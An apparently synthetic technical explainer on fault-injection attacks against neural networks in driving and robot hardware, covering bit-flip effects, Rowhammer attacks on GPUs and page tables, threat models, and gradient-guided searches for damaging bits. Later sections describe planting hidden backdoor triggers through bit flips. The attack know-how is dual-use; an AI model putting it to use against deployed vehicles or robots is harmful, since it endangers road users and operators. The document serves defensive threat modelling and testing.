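# Protecting neural-network outputs from fault-injection attacks on edge and autonomous-driving hardware

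## How a flipped bit changes a network's output

A fault-injection attack deliberately causes hardware errors to change what a program computes. The typical error is a bit flip, in which a stored 0 becomes a 1 or vice versa. Neural networks are particularly vulnerable because nearly everything that determines their behaviour is stored in memory as numbers, and a network usually keeps running when a few of those numbers are wrong. Its output still arrives on time and in the normal form, but may be incorrect. If the network steers a car, the car may leave its lane.

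The network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, which are numbers set during training, and then applies a simple function such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The results, called activations, are the input to the next layer. The network computes new activations for each input but uses the same weights every time.

### One camera frame through a driving network

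openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system from the company comma.ai, makes a convenient example because researchers can inspect its network. It keeps a car in its lane and at a distance from the car ahead while a human driver supervises. At start-up, software loads the weights into DRAM, the device's main memory. The version that Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Lao Siji*, adapted has 352.9 million parameters in the part that interprets images, 16.2 million in the part that combines information over time and plans a path, and 12.5 million in further outputs, including an estimate of the vehicle ahead. At 16 bits each, that would come to about 6.1 billion bits, any of which can flip.

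The camera supplies a frame 20 times a second, according to *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models* (2022). Most of the arithmetic then falls to a GPU, a chip that does many multiplications at once. In 2021 Xiang, Wang and colleagues, in *AegisDNN*, set out the traffic for a single layer: the software copies the layer's weights and input from the CPU's memory to the GPU's, starts the GPU program for that layer, and copies the result back. (Many systems leave the weights in GPU memory between frames to save time.)

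The network's last layers produce the lane geometry, the state of the vehicle ahead and the path the car should follow. *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an openpilot design in which these outputs go to a steering planner and a speed planner, whose commands reach the car over CAN, the wiring that links its control units. With *openpilot 0.10*, comma.ai later removed the optimisation step that turned the network's prediction into a smooth steering plan, and the matching step for speed in one of the two driving modes. In these cases, a wrong output now passes through one stage fewer before it reaches the car's controls.

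### Where corruption enters, and how long it stays

An error can alter a weight, an activation, the image after the camera has delivered it, or the program code that determines which operations run. Code faults are easy to overlook, and a defence that inspects only the weights will miss them. An electromagnetic pulse can make a processor skip an instruction, and *The Weight of a Bit* (Breier, Kučerák and Hou, 2026) cites an earlier demonstration in which one skipped instruction changed the prediction of a small network on a microcontroller. *From Arithmetic to Logic* (Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues, 2026) also mentions attacks on compiled network programs.

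A bit flip in a weight usually lasts longer than one in an activation. Software writes the weights to memory once and then only reads them, so a flipped weight enters the computation for every later frame until the model is reloaded. Activations are computed anew for each frame, so a flipped one normally disappears when the next frame overwrites it. *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) makes the same distinction in its experiments, keeping weight faults in place for a whole pass through the test images and injecting new activation faults for each image.

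Faults also persist on real hardware. Kučerák, Breier and Hou (2026), in *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2*, fired single electromagnetic pulses at a USB accelerator running image classifiers. At the most sensitive spots on the chip, accuracy fell below 5% in 18 to 31% of trials and stayed there until the experimenters reloaded the model. Pulses had the same effect when the device was idle with the model already loaded. Checking the weights only at start-up therefore does not protect against a bit flipped later in the drive.

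In driving networks, a flipped activation can affect more than one frame, because these networks carry information from one frame to the next. openpilot's older lane-detection network was recurrent, meaning that part of its output for one frame became input for the next. The planning part of *openpilot 0.10.3* reads a sequence of image features instead, and the version that Gao and colleagues used takes eight pairs of frames 0.2 seconds apart, a span of 1.4 seconds. If the software keeps the features of earlier frames rather than recomputing them, one bad activation could influence the plan for more than a second, or some 40 metres at motorway speed. In a design with a fixed window, the error ends once the affected features leave the window, whereas a flipped weight persists.

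### Why the position of the bit matters

In a signed 8-bit integer, the bits from right to left are worth 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64, and the leftmost bit is worth −128 (a scheme called two's complement). The number 3 is stored as 00000011. Flipping the leftmost bit gives 10000011, which is −128 + 3 = −125. A single flip can change an 8-bit integer by at most 128, and no combination of flips can take it outside the range from −128 to 127.

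Quantisation rounds each weight to a whole number of fixed-size steps and stores that number as an integer. With a step of 0.01, a bit flip that turns the integer 3 into −125 changes the weight from 0.03 to −1.25. The error is large, but −1.25 is still a value that the format can represent in normal operation.

Floating-point numbers behave very differently. The 32-bit format has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 mantissa bits, and its ordinary values follow the formula

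value = (−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − 127) × 1.mantissa

The number 0.5 is 2^−1, so its stored exponent is 126, or 01111110 in binary. The top exponent bit is worth 128. Flipping it gives an exponent of 254 and a value of 2^127, about 1.7 × 10^38. Ko, Yeon and colleagues (2026), in *RangeGuard*, use the same example for bfloat16, a 16-bit format with the same eight exponent bits. Other flips in the same 0.5 do far less:

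| Bit flipped in 0.5 (32-bit) | Direction | New value |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | 0 to 1 | −0.5 |
| Top exponent bit | 0 to 1 | 1.7 × 10^38 |
| Second exponent bit | 1 to 0 | 2.7 × 10^−20 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| Top mantissa bit | 0 to 1 | 0.75 |
| Lowest mantissa bit | 0 to 1 | 0.50000006 |

According to Ko and colleagues, flipping exponent bit p (counting from zero at the lowest bit) multiplies or divides a number by 2^(2^p). Changing a 0 to a 1 multiplies the number and can make it extremely large, while changing a 1 to a 0 divides it, bringing it closer to zero, so the error never exceeds the original value. Flipping the sign bit produces an error of exactly twice the original value, and flipping one mantissa bit produces an error of at most half the original value.

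*Designing DNNs for a trade-off between robustness and processing performance* (2024) points out that the top exponent bit is 0 in every value smaller than 2 in magnitude, which includes most weights, so a flip there nearly always changes a 0 to a 1. This turns a weight of exactly 1 into infinity, and one between 1 and 2 into NaN ("not a number"), a code for an invalid result that also invalidates the sums it enters. A very large finite weight still overwhelms everything else its layer adds up. In *Terminal Brain Damage*, Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019) counted the single flips that reduced the accuracy of five image classifiers by more than a tenth, and every one went from 0 to 1. The effect is slightly less extreme in shorter formats. Zhao and colleagues report that openpilot 0.10.3 uses 16-bit floats; in the standard version of that format, with five exponent bits, the same flip turns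 0.5 into 32,768, which is still far too large for a weight.

Researchers disagree more about the sign bit. Hong and colleagues argued that a sign flip cannot do severe damage, since a typical weight lies between −1 and 1 and the flip changes it by at most 2. But an attacker can pick out larger weights. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (2025) describes an attack that does this, and in vision models its sign flips were usually more destructive than exponent flips. Ten sign flips cut the accuracy of the classifier VGG-11 by 91.8%, while ten flips of the top exponent bit cut it by 53.9%. Zhao and colleagues searched openpilot's network for the most damaging bits and found that they were mostly exponent and sign bits. A defender with a limited budget should protect both and can largely leave the mantissa unprotected.

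Measurements confirm the advantage of integers. Breier and colleagues stored four image classifiers on a memory chip in four number formats and hit the chip with one electromagnetic pulse at a time. On average, 6 to 7.5% of the bits changed, whichever format they used. In one 32-bit floating-point network, a block of weights ranged from −1.04 to 0.76 before the pulse and from about −3.4 × 10^38 to 3.4 × 10^38 after it. The floating-point networks lost almost all their accuracy, while the integer networks generally kept much more of theirs.

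Bacellar and colleagues derive the expected error for integers whose bits flip randomly and independently. When flips are rare, the expected squared error of a weight grows with the sum of the squares of its bits' place values. For an 8-bit weight that sum is 21,845. The top bit contributes 16,384 of it, so it accounts for three quarters of the expected squared error.

Quantisation limits what one flip can do, but it doesn't make a network safe. Breier and colleagues cite an attack in which about 13 well-chosen flips brought a quantised network's accuracy close to zero. Quantised networks also need step sizes, which are often stored as floating-point numbers, and a flip in a step size rescales every weight that shares it.

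### Accidents, attacks and adversarial images

Bits can also flip without an attacker, because of cosmic radiation or because memory is run at too low a voltage to save power. Such accidents are rare for a single device. Ko and colleagues cite a 54-day training run by Meta on 16,384 data-centre GPUs, in which uncorrectable memory errors caused 72 interruptions. That is about one interruption per GPU every 34 years. Memory in a car differs from memory in a data centre, so this figure is only a rough guide.

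A malicious fault changes bits in memory just as an accidental one does, but the attacker can choose which bit to flip. This is true whether the attacker uses an electromagnetic pulse, a laser or Rowhammer, which flips bits in one memory row by accessing nearby rows very rapidly. Hong and colleagues cite an earlier result in which random errors in 2,600 of a network's 2.5 million parameters reduced its accuracy by no more than 5%. They found, by contrast, that one specific flip could reduce most networks' accuracy by over 90%. Tests with random faults can therefore support a claim about radiation, but they provide very little evidence about an attacker who knows which bit to flip.

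Adversarial images are a separate problem from flipped bits. The attacker changes what the camera sees, for example by putting stickers on a road sign, so the network gets a misleading picture but processes it with correct weights and arithmetic. Memory protection and checked arithmetic don't prevent this, and a network trained to resist adversarial images can still fail when a bit in one of its weights flips.

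### Silent errors and how memory catches them

Silent data corruption (SDC) is a wrong output produced without a crash or error message. Xiang and colleagues count an SDC whenever a fault changes the network's top-ranked answer. If the network mistakes a lorry for a bridge even without faults, the same mistake after a bit flip does not count. This definition suits classifiers, but openpilot outputs distances, speeds and positions. Almost any flip changes some decimal place in these values, so a tester has to decide how large a deviation counts as SDC.

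The bit error rate (BER) is the number of faulty bits divided by the total number of bits in memory. For the 6.1 billion bits of the openpilot example, a BER of one in a billion means about six flips. The rate depends on how many bits are wrong but not on which ones, so it describes radiation better than an attacker who chooses which bits to flip.

Error-correcting code (ECC) memory stores extra bits, computed from the data, that let the hardware detect flips and sometimes repair them. The common kind can repair any single flipped bit in a protected block but can only detect two, which is why Zhao and colleagues study double flips. The hardware still reports a double flip, so the outcome depends on whether the system acts on that report. Many small devices have less protection than servers because, as Bacellar and colleagues note, they often lack the energy and chip area for it.

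### A trusted processor that is slow and a fast one that is not trusted

An enclave, also called a trusted execution environment (TEE), is a protected area of a processor. Other software, even the operating system, cannot read or change the code and data inside it. In Intel's version, SGX, the processor encrypts the enclave's memory and checks it for changes before use, so a flipped bit there causes a detected error instead of a wrong steering angle.

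The obstacle to running the whole driving network inside an enclave is time. A deadline is the latest moment at which a result is still useful. At 20 frames a second, a network that must finish each frame before the next arrives has 50 milliseconds per frame. Designers compare the deadline with the worst-case execution time (WCET), the longest time they assume the computation can take. They can't rely on a typical time, such as the median of 42 milliseconds per frame that Gao and colleagues report on a desktop GPU, because it doesn't show how long the slowest frame takes. Xiang and colleagues estimate the WCET by running each network many times and taking the longest time they observe, but they acknowledge that another run could take longer.

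Enclaves lengthen all of these times. An SGX enclave runs on the CPU, which is much slower than a GPU at this work, and encrypting and checking the data slows each memory access. Protected memory is also limited to 128 MB on the Intel processors that Xiang and colleagues considered, while the weights in the openpilot example take up roughly 760 MB, so the system would have to keep swapping encrypted data in and out.

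The GPU is faster than the enclave, but Xiang and colleagues class it as untrusted, along with DRAM, the operating system and the device drivers. Offloading, which means sending part of the computation from the enclave to an untrusted processor, saves time, but an attacker may have altered the results by the time they return. A designer can keep only the most vulnerable layers inside the enclave and accept some risk in the rest, or can let the GPU do the heavy arithmetic and look for a way to check the results that takes much less computation than repeating it.

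## Deciding which attackers to defend against

Which defences are worth building depends on which attackers they have to stop. A checksum over a network's weights detects a bit that another program flipped in memory, but it doesn't protect against an attacker who controls the operating system, because that attacker can turn the check off or give it a clean copy of the weights while the network runs on a damaged one. Designers specify in a threat model who might attack, what access those attackers start with, what they want, and which attacks the design will not try to handle.

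*GDDRHammer*, by Hu, Brown and colleagues, describes an attack on graphics cards and defines its threat model in one paragraph. The attacker can run ordinary programs on the machine's CPU and GPU but has no administrator rights, and physical access is out of scope. The operating system is fully updated, and the graphics card has its default settings, with error-correcting memory off. A defender can see from this that turning on error correction would remove one of the attack's conditions, and that a stronger lock on the case would not help against it.

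A car or robot needs a longer statement because the harm happens outside the computer. The designer starts with the outputs that could hurt someone. In the openpilot example, these are the planned path and the estimate of the vehicle ahead. The designer then works backwards through everything that can change them, including the commands sent to the car after the network has finished, and asks who could run a program near each one or physically reach it. In a car, that might include app developers, the update service, a workshop, a previous owner and the next person to rent it.

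The attacker's aim matters too. Making a network misread one particular road sign usually takes more bit flips, in more carefully chosen places, than making it useless. If the vehicle has no safe way to carry on without the network, an attacker who wants to disable it may only need to crash the computer. Attackers also differ in how much time they have. Hu and colleagues note that the first attack on a graphics card took about 30 hours to search four blocks of memory and found eight flips. A malicious app that has been on the system for a month has time for such a search, unlike someone who borrows the car for an afternoon.

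For a delivery robot that lets customers install their own software, the designer might assume an attacker who can run a program with an ordinary user's rights, can use the GPU, and knows the weights because the network is public. The attacker has several weeks and wants to make the robot leave the pavement. The designer also assumes that the attacker can't open the case, and doesn't claim to protect against one who can.

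### Ways to cause a fault, and the access each needs

Rowhammer requires the least access, since the attacker only needs to run a program on the same machine. DRAM stores each bit as electric charge in a capacitor, and the capacitors are arranged in rows. The charge leaks, so the memory rewrites every row at regular intervals (every 32 milliseconds in GDDR6, which is common on graphics cards). Each time a program opens a row, capacitors in neighbouring rows lose a little extra charge. If the program opens the row many thousands of times before the next rewrite, a neighbouring capacitor can lose enough charge for its bit to read as the opposite value. The program never accesses the row it corrupts, so the access rights that keep programs out of each other's memory don't prevent the attack.

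Manufacturers responded with circuits inside the memory chip that detect heavily used rows and refresh their neighbours early. Researchers keep finding ways round them. DDR5, the newest common type of PC memory, has a more sophisticated version of these circuits than DDR4, but *Phoenix* still flipped bits on all 15 DDR5 devices it tested.

A Rowhammer attacker has limited choice over which bits to flip, because only certain memory cells are weak enough and their positions differ from chip to chip. The attacker has to find weak cells by hammering their own memory, then get the victim's data stored in one. The threat model should also cover devices that access memory directly. *Thunderhammer* (2025) demonstrates bit flips through PCIe, the connection used for expansion cards, and through Thunderbolt over a USB-C socket. It also describes earlier work that hammered a machine's memory through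 its network card, although this works only if the machine's handling of incoming packets bypasses the processor's cache.

An attacker can gain control of the operating system through a software vulnerability, a stolen update-signing key, or an insider. They then hardly need fault injection, because they can write any values into memory outside an enclave. On some processors, however, privileged software can set the chip's voltage and clock speed, and an attacker can push these outside the safe range to cause wrong results in code they cannot otherwise access. Researchers have broken enclaves this way, which matters when choosing one.

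An attacker with physical access to the device can cause the same disturbance. A processor's circuits need a certain time after each clock tick to settle on a result. If the supply voltage dips for an instant, the circuits slow down, and the processor may capture a wrong value at the next tick or skip an instruction. A clock tick that comes too early has the same effect. Engineers call both kinds of disturbance glitches. The attacker normally has to open the device, solder wires close to the chip and find the right moment by trial and error, which can take thousands of restarts.

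Electromagnetic pulses can cause faults without a wired connection to the chip, but the coil has to be very close to it. In the laboratory, Kučerák and colleagues used this method on a USB accelerator, and Breier and colleagues used it on a memory chip. Lasers are more precise and can hit a small group of transistors, but the attacker usually has to remove the chip's packaging to expose the silicon. These attacks are realistic for someone with a workbench and their own unit, but much less so for someone trying to interfere with a car in traffic.

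### From one bad weight to the whole machine

*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) was the first demonstration of Rowhammer on the memory of a discrete graphics card, an NVIDIA RTX A6000 workstation card with 48 GB of GDDR6. In its scenario, error correction is off, and the attacker and victim take turns on the same card, as customers of a cloud service might. The attacker runs an ordinary program written in CUDA, NVIDIA's GPU programming platform. Lin and colleagues hammered four of the card's several hundred memory banks (blocks of rows that share circuitry) and got eight bit flips, at least one in each of the four.

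Lin and colleagues arranged for a single bit flip to hit the top exponent bit of a 16-bit floating-point weight in each of five image classifiers. Accuracy fell by 56 to 80 percentage points, in one case from 80% to 0.1%. They found no flips on an RTX 3080, which uses GDDR6 memory like the card they attacked, or on an A100, a data-centre card with a different kind of memory. They suggest that the memory supplier, the individual chip or the temperature might explain the difference.

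This result required a shared graphics card, and a driving computer doesn't share its GPU with untrusted users, so a carmaker could reasonably have set it aside. That became harder to justify in 2026, when three further attacks used bit flips to take over the machine, without needing another user's neural network as a target.

All three target page tables. A page table translates the addresses a program uses into physical locations in memory, and a program cannot reach a location that its page table leaves out. NVIDIA's cards keep these tables in the card's own memory, where a bit can flip as easily as in a weight. If a flip changes an entry in the attacker's own table so that it points to a page holding page tables, the attacker can edit those tables and reach any location in the card's memory.

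Hu and colleagues induced far more bit flips than GPUHammer had, averaging 129 per bank. They also tested 25 cards from two NVIDIA generations and found nearly all of the RTX A6000s vulnerable, so GPUHammer's 2025 result was not caused by one faulty card. Their GPU program changed the field in a page-table entry that determines whether an address lies on the graphics card or in the computer's main memory, which let it read and write all of the CPU's memory. *GeForge*, by Wan, Guo and colleagues, also forges GPU page tables. Tom's Hardware reports that it produced 1,171 flips on an RTX 3060, a consumer card, and 202 on an RTX A6000.

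Both attacks fail if the computer's IOMMU is on. This hardware unit restricts which parts of main memory a device such as a graphics card can access. According to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026), PC firmware leaves it off by default, so many machines that have one are unprotected.

The third attack works with the IOMMU on. A graphics card has to exchange data with its driver, so the IOMMU must let the card write to some of the driver's memory, and the driver trusts the data there. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) corrupted that data to make the driver, which runs with kernel privileges, write to places it should not have. This gave them a root shell, a command line with full control of the machine. The attacker started as an ordinary user of the GPU, and no other user had to be on the system.

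| Attack | Cards with flips | Flips reported | What the attacker gained | With the IOMMU on? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer (2025) | RTX A6000 | 8 in four banks | Wrong outputs from another user's network | Not relevant |
| GDDRHammer (2026) | Nearly all RTX A6000s tested | 129 per bank on average | Read and write access to all CPU memory | Fails |
| GeForge (2026) | RTX 3060, RTX A6000 | 1,171 and 202 | Control of the whole system | Fails |
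| GPUBreach (2026) | RTX A6000 | 5.6 per bank | Root shell | Works |

Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) report the GPUBreach flip rate as part of a comparison in *GPUThor*. They have since gained the same kind of control on a card with error correction switched on.

For a neural network's defender, whether an attacker can gain root access matters more than how many bits they can flip. An attacker who can cause eight flips in fixed places depends on one of them landing on an important weight. An attacker with root can replace all the weights, or leave them intact and alter activations, camera frames or the planned path on its way to the steering controller. They can also disable any monitoring that runs as ordinary software.

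In GPUBreach, Lin and colleagues also used their control of the card's memory to change a single branch instruction in cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for matrix arithmetic. Models that had been up to 80% accurate dropped to 0%, although every weight was still correct. Since many networks use the same library, the attacker doesn't need to know which model is running.

An attacker who controls the operating system still can't read or change what is inside an enclave, as long as the enclave's own protections work. This is the main reason to use one. But the operating system decides when the enclave gets processor time, so the attacker can delay a result past its deadline or stop the enclave altogether. If camera frames reach the enclave through an ordinary driver, the attacker can replace them on the way in. The attacker can also replace the steering command on the way out, unless the enclave signs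 it and the receiving controller checks the signature.

### How much of this applies to a car or robot

The four attacks in the table used graphics cards with GDDR6 memory. For driving computers, however, most manufacturers choose LPDDR4 or LPDDR5, low-power memory also used in phones, according to 42HOW, a Chinese site on the car industry. NVIDIA (2025) reports that DRIVE AGX Thor, its current development kit for automated driving, has 64 GB of LPDDR5X and a GPU on the same chip as the CPU. The related Jetson Thor boards for robots also use LPDDR5X, according to ServeTheHome.

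Tesla's HW4 driving computer is one exception. According to the chip-industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, it has 16 GB of GDDR6 made by Micron, the same type of memory as the cards that the researchers attacked. Its processor is different, though, so an attacker would have to work out afresh how it arranges data in memory. Two of NVIDIA's older kits, DRIVE PX 2 from 2016 and Pegasus from 2018, had graphics processors separate from their main chips. Anyone still running one of these kits would need to check which memory it has.

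LPDDR is not inherently safer than other types of memory. Hu and colleagues cite measurements in which the first bit flip appeared after about 139,000 row openings in DDR3, 10,000 in DDR4 and 4,800 in LPDDR4. Lin and colleagues give a figure of about 12,000 for the GDDR6 on the RTX A6000. In laboratory tests, *Revisiting RowHammer* (2020) also found two or three flips in the same memory word more often in LPDDR4 chips than in DDR3 or DDR4. Error correction that can repair only one flip per word cannot fix these. These tests used equipment that drives the memory chip directly. A program on a finished board has to work through caches, a memory controller and the chip's own protection, so the numbers are evidence of weak cells but do not establish that an attack would succeed.

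Programs have, however, flipped bits on similar hardware. GPUHammer cites an earlier attack that flipped bits in LPDDR memory from the integrated GPU of an Arm chip, and GPUBreach lists LPDDR4 and its successors among the memories with demonstrated flips. *BridgeHammer* (2026) attacks the hardware most like a robot's computer. It uses Rowhammer in memory shared by a CPU and an integrated GPU to plant a backdoor in a network, which then behaves normally until it sees a trigger the attacker has chosen. NVIDIA's Jetson boards also share memory this way, and *BridgeHammer* cites the data sheet of one of them, the Xavier NX.

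Shared memory may let an attacker skip a step. On a workstation, GDDRHammer has to cross from the graphics card to the CPU's separate memory, and the IOMMU can block that crossing. On a board with one pool of memory, the network's weights and the operating system's page tables may be in the same chips, so a bit flip could hit either directly. Rowhammer attacks from the CPU have been able to do this for a decade. Whether it works on a given board depends on how the system allocates memory, and the designer can only find out by testing.

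NVIDIA's advice is consistent with this uncertainty. In a July 2025 notice quoted by The Hacker News (2025), NVIDIA said that the risk "varies based on DRAM device, platform, design specification, and system settings". TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* reports that the notice recommends error correction for a list of products that includes Jetson, though this doesn't show that anyone has flipped a bit on a Jetson. In August 2026 NVIDIA published further guidance for its GPUs and its systems-on-chip, which include Jetson and DRIVE. According to a summary by OSG (2026), which coordinates shared computing for researchers, NVIDIA recommends using error correction and the IOMMU together because error correction alone is not a complete fix.

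No one seems to have published a Rowhammer test of a DRIVE computer or Tesla's HW4 board, or publicly demonstrated an attack that starts with an unprivileged program on a production car and ends with a wrong steering command. This is only weak evidence that these systems are safe, because researchers tested the RTX A6000 for its wide availability and ease of programming, whereas production driving computers are expensive and locked down. The RTX 3080 result also shows that tests of one device are a poor guide to another, even when both use the same type of memory.

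Which attackers to defend against depends partly on who can run a program on the vehicle's computer. If the computer runs only software that the manufacturer has signed, the attacker first needs another vulnerability, perhaps in the code that handles network traffic or media files. They can then use Rowhammer to get from that compromised program to the rest of the system. The attacker doesn't need this first vulnerability on a robot that runs its owner's programs alongside its driving network, or in a car whose central computer runs both entertainment apps and driving functions without strictly separating them in memory.

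### Attacks with the device in hand

Physical fault injection has already worked on a driving computer. At the Chaos Communication Congress in December 2023, TU Berlin researchers Niclas Kühnapfel, Christian Werling and Hans Niklas Jacob demonstrated a voltage glitch that gave them root access to Tesla's Autopilot computer. They could then extract its code, user data and a secret key unique to the device. They did not use the glitch to make the driving network produce a wrong output. Laboratory experiments have corrupted neural networks with electromagnetic pulses, but they targeted small accelerators and memory chips. Nobody has yet publicly used fault injection to corrupt a neural network's output on a vehicle.

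An attacker with physical access to a device may not need to inject a fault. NVD's *CVE-2026-24154* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a flaw in Jetson Linux, the operating system for Jetson boards. Exploiting it requires physical access but no password and little skill, and the database rates its possible effect on secrecy, integrity and availability as high. The affected versions include 38.2, those from 36.0 up to but not including 36.5, and those before 35.6.4. Installing an update costs far less than shielding a chip against lasers.

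The threat model should include attackers with physical access, because an attacker can buy one vehicle to learn how to attack others. With root access to their own car, they can copy the network's weights, work out which bits do the most damage when corrupted, and look for software vulnerabilities that can be exploited remotely. If every vehicle shares a secret key, one opened device exposes them all. Anyone who can open a privately owned car's computer could cut its brake lines instead, which is a fair reason to leave out physical attacks aimed only at that car. That reason is weaker for delivery robots and driverless taxis, which spend hours in public without an owner nearby.

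A reasonable minimum for a networked vehicle is therefore to defend against the unprivileged program, assume that it may take over the operating system, and prevent secrets taken from one opened device from being used to compromise others. Resisting physical faults during operation costs more and makes most sense where strangers can reach the hardware. The table describes the three attackers for the openpilot-like system used so far, with an enclave added. All three are assumed to know the network's design and weights.

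| Attacker | Starting access | Can see | Can change | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprivileged program | Runs code on the CPU and perhaps the GPU, without administrator rights | Its own memory, and the timing of its memory accesses | Its own data, plus a few bits in nearby rows, including weights, activations or page tables | The memory chip determines which bits can flip. A flip in a page table can turn this attacker into the next one |
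| Compromised operating system | Full control of all ordinary software, including drivers | Everything in CPU and GPU memory outside the enclave, and all data entering or leaving it in unencrypted form | Weights, activations, program code, camera frames, results from the GPU and outgoing commands. Can also delay or stop the enclave | Cannot read or alter the inside of the enclave while its protection holds |
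| Person with the device in hand | Can open the case, attach equipment and restart the device as often as needed | Unencrypted storage and signals between chips, and sometimes secret keys | Voltage, clock, individual instructions, memory contents, cables and whole components. May gain root this way | Works on one device at a time, unless devices share secrets. Whether the enclave holds depends on its design |

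## Measuring the damage bit flips do, from wrong labels to collisions

How much harm an attacker can do with a few bit flips depends on the network. A defender can measure this in software, without inducing faults in physical memory, by flipping bits in a copy of the network, running it on recorded inputs and comparing its outputs with those of an intact copy. The result depends heavily on how the defender chooses the bits.

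### Random injection and what it misses

The simplest method is to flip bits at random, repeat the test many times and count how often the output is wrong. This suits accidental faults, but a network can pass every random test and still have many bits that an attacker could use.

If a tester flips one random bit in each of n tests and never sees a wrong output, the true share of harmful bits could still be as high as 1 − 0.025^(1/n), the upper end of the exact 95% confidence interval. For 1,000 tests, that is 0.37%. The image classifier ResNet-18 has about 93.5 million bits of weights when stored as 8-bit integers, so about 340,000 of them could be harmful even if 1,000 tests produced no wrong outputs.

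Testing every bit would find all the harmful ones, but it can take far too long. Chen, Li and colleagues (2019) estimate in *BinFI* that testing one operation of VGG16, a large classifier, on a single image would take more than 276,525 hours, or 31 years.

BinFI takes a shortcut based on most neural-network operations being monotonic, or nearly so: increasing the input error does not reduce the output error. If flipping one bit of a stored number changes the network's answer, flipping a higher-value bit in the same direction should change it too. BinFI therefore starts with a bit in the middle of the number. If the answer changes, BinFI moves to lower bits, and otherwise to higher ones, until it reaches the boundary between harmful and harmless flips. For a 32-bit number, this takes about a fifth of the tests needed to check every bit.

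Chen and colleagues compared BinFI with exhaustive tests on networks that included steering models from comma.ai and NVIDIA. On average, BinFI found 99.56% of the harmful bits, while random injection with the same number of tests found about 19%. Even with as many tests as there were bits, random injection found only about 63%, because it drew some bits several times and others never. However, random injection takes less computation if the tester only wants the average SDC rate.

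BinFI has two drawbacks as a security test. It flips bits in activations but not in weights, because Chen and colleagues designed it for radiation faults in processors whose memory has error correction. It also flips one bit at a time, so it can't find flips that do serious damage only in combination.

### Letting the gradient choose the bits

Such groups matter most in quantised networks, where a single flip can change a weight only by a limited amount. *Bit-Flip Attack* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019) searched for them using the gradient, which measures how much a slight change in each weight would change the network's error. The search used the gradient to increase the error, rather than to reduce it as training does.

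In each round, the search picks from each layer the bit with the steepest gradient. It flips each of these bits in turn, measures the error and restores the bit. It then keeps the one flip that did the most damage and starts the next round from the damaged network. For the larger classifiers, the search needed 256 sample images. It treated the intact network's outputs as the correct answers, so it didn't need labels.

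Flipping 13 of the 93 million bits in an 8-bit ResNet-18 cut its accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%, the level of random guessing among 1,000 categories. The figure of 13 is the median of five trials. Flipping 100 random bits lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, which is unsurprising because the chance of hitting any of those 13 bits is about 1 in 72,000. The larger ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 needed 11 flips each.

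The number of flips needed varied between trials because each used different sample images. One smaller network needed 8 flips in one trial and 31 in another. A search that keeps only the best flip in each round can also miss better combinations. The number of flips it finds is enough to wreck the network, but an attacker might need fewer.

The damage also depends on which layer the flips hit. In a VGG16 trained on small images, 20 flips in the first layer reduced accuracy to 10%, again the level of guessing, while 20 flips in the last layer left it at 85%. Rakin and colleagues suggest that errors grow as they pass through later layers, although in ResNets the search spread its flips more evenly across layers. AegisDNN measures the damage from flips in each layer to decide what to protect.

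A search for damaging bit flips can overstate the danger from Rowhammer, which flips only weak memory cells. *DeepHammer* (2020) limits its search to flips that the actual memory can produce, using a record of which bits flip and in which direction. A tester who has such a record for the target board should run the search with and without this limit. The unrestricted search measures how fragile the network is, and the restricted one measures what Rowhammer could do to it on that board, a result that doesn't apply to other boards.

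### Attacks that leave most answers correct

Some attacks change only the answers the attacker cares about, which makes them harder to notice than an attack that drops a network's accuracy to 0.1%. *T-BFA* (2020) describes flips that make a network assign all images, or only those from one chosen class, to a class of the attacker's choice. *Targeted Attack against Deep Neural Networks via Flipping Limited Weight Bits* (2021) narrows the target to one particular image, which the attacker doesn't have to alter.

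An attacker can also plant a hidden trigger, known as a backdoor or trojan. *ROBBIN* (2026) defines this with two equations. If w stands for the modified weights, then

f(x, w) = y and f(x + δ, w) = t

where x is an ordinary input, y is its correct answer, δ is the trigger and t is the answer the attacker wants. Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, give the example of speed-limit signs that a network reads correctly until they carry the trigger, and then reads as stop signs.

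*TBT* (2019) claims to present the first attack that plants a trigger by flipping bits in a network already in use. In *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models*, Tol, Islam and colleagues (2021) found that many simulated attacks required flips that memory could not realistically produce, then used Rowhammer to plant a trigger on real hardware. Many attacks needed tens or hundreds of flips. Li and colleagues reduced this to one in full-precision networks, and *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* describes a one-flip attack on quantised networks.

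Triggers also work on networks that control movement. *FlipVLA* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) attacked two networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. With 68 bit flips, the attack made the simulated robot fail when a chosen object was in view, with attack success rates between 90% and 100%. Without the object, the robot's success rate fell by at most 1.5 percentage points. In one set of trials, the trigger was a red mug, and the robot never completed its task with that mug in view. With a green or blue mug, it succeeded at least 94% of the time. An orange mug lowered its success rate to between 65% and 83%, so a similar colour sometimes set off the attack.

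Testing accuracy on ordinary inputs is very unlikely to expose such a trigger, because the tester doesn't know which object to show. Comparing the weights with a trusted copy would expose the changed bits whatever the trigger is.

### What the attacker has to know

Most of these attacks are white-box, meaning the attacker knows the network's architecture and exact weights and has some sample data. That assumption is realistic for openpilot, whose weights are public, and for any vehicle if someone has opened its computer and copied the contents. A manufacturer might still hope to stop other attackers by keeping the weights secret.

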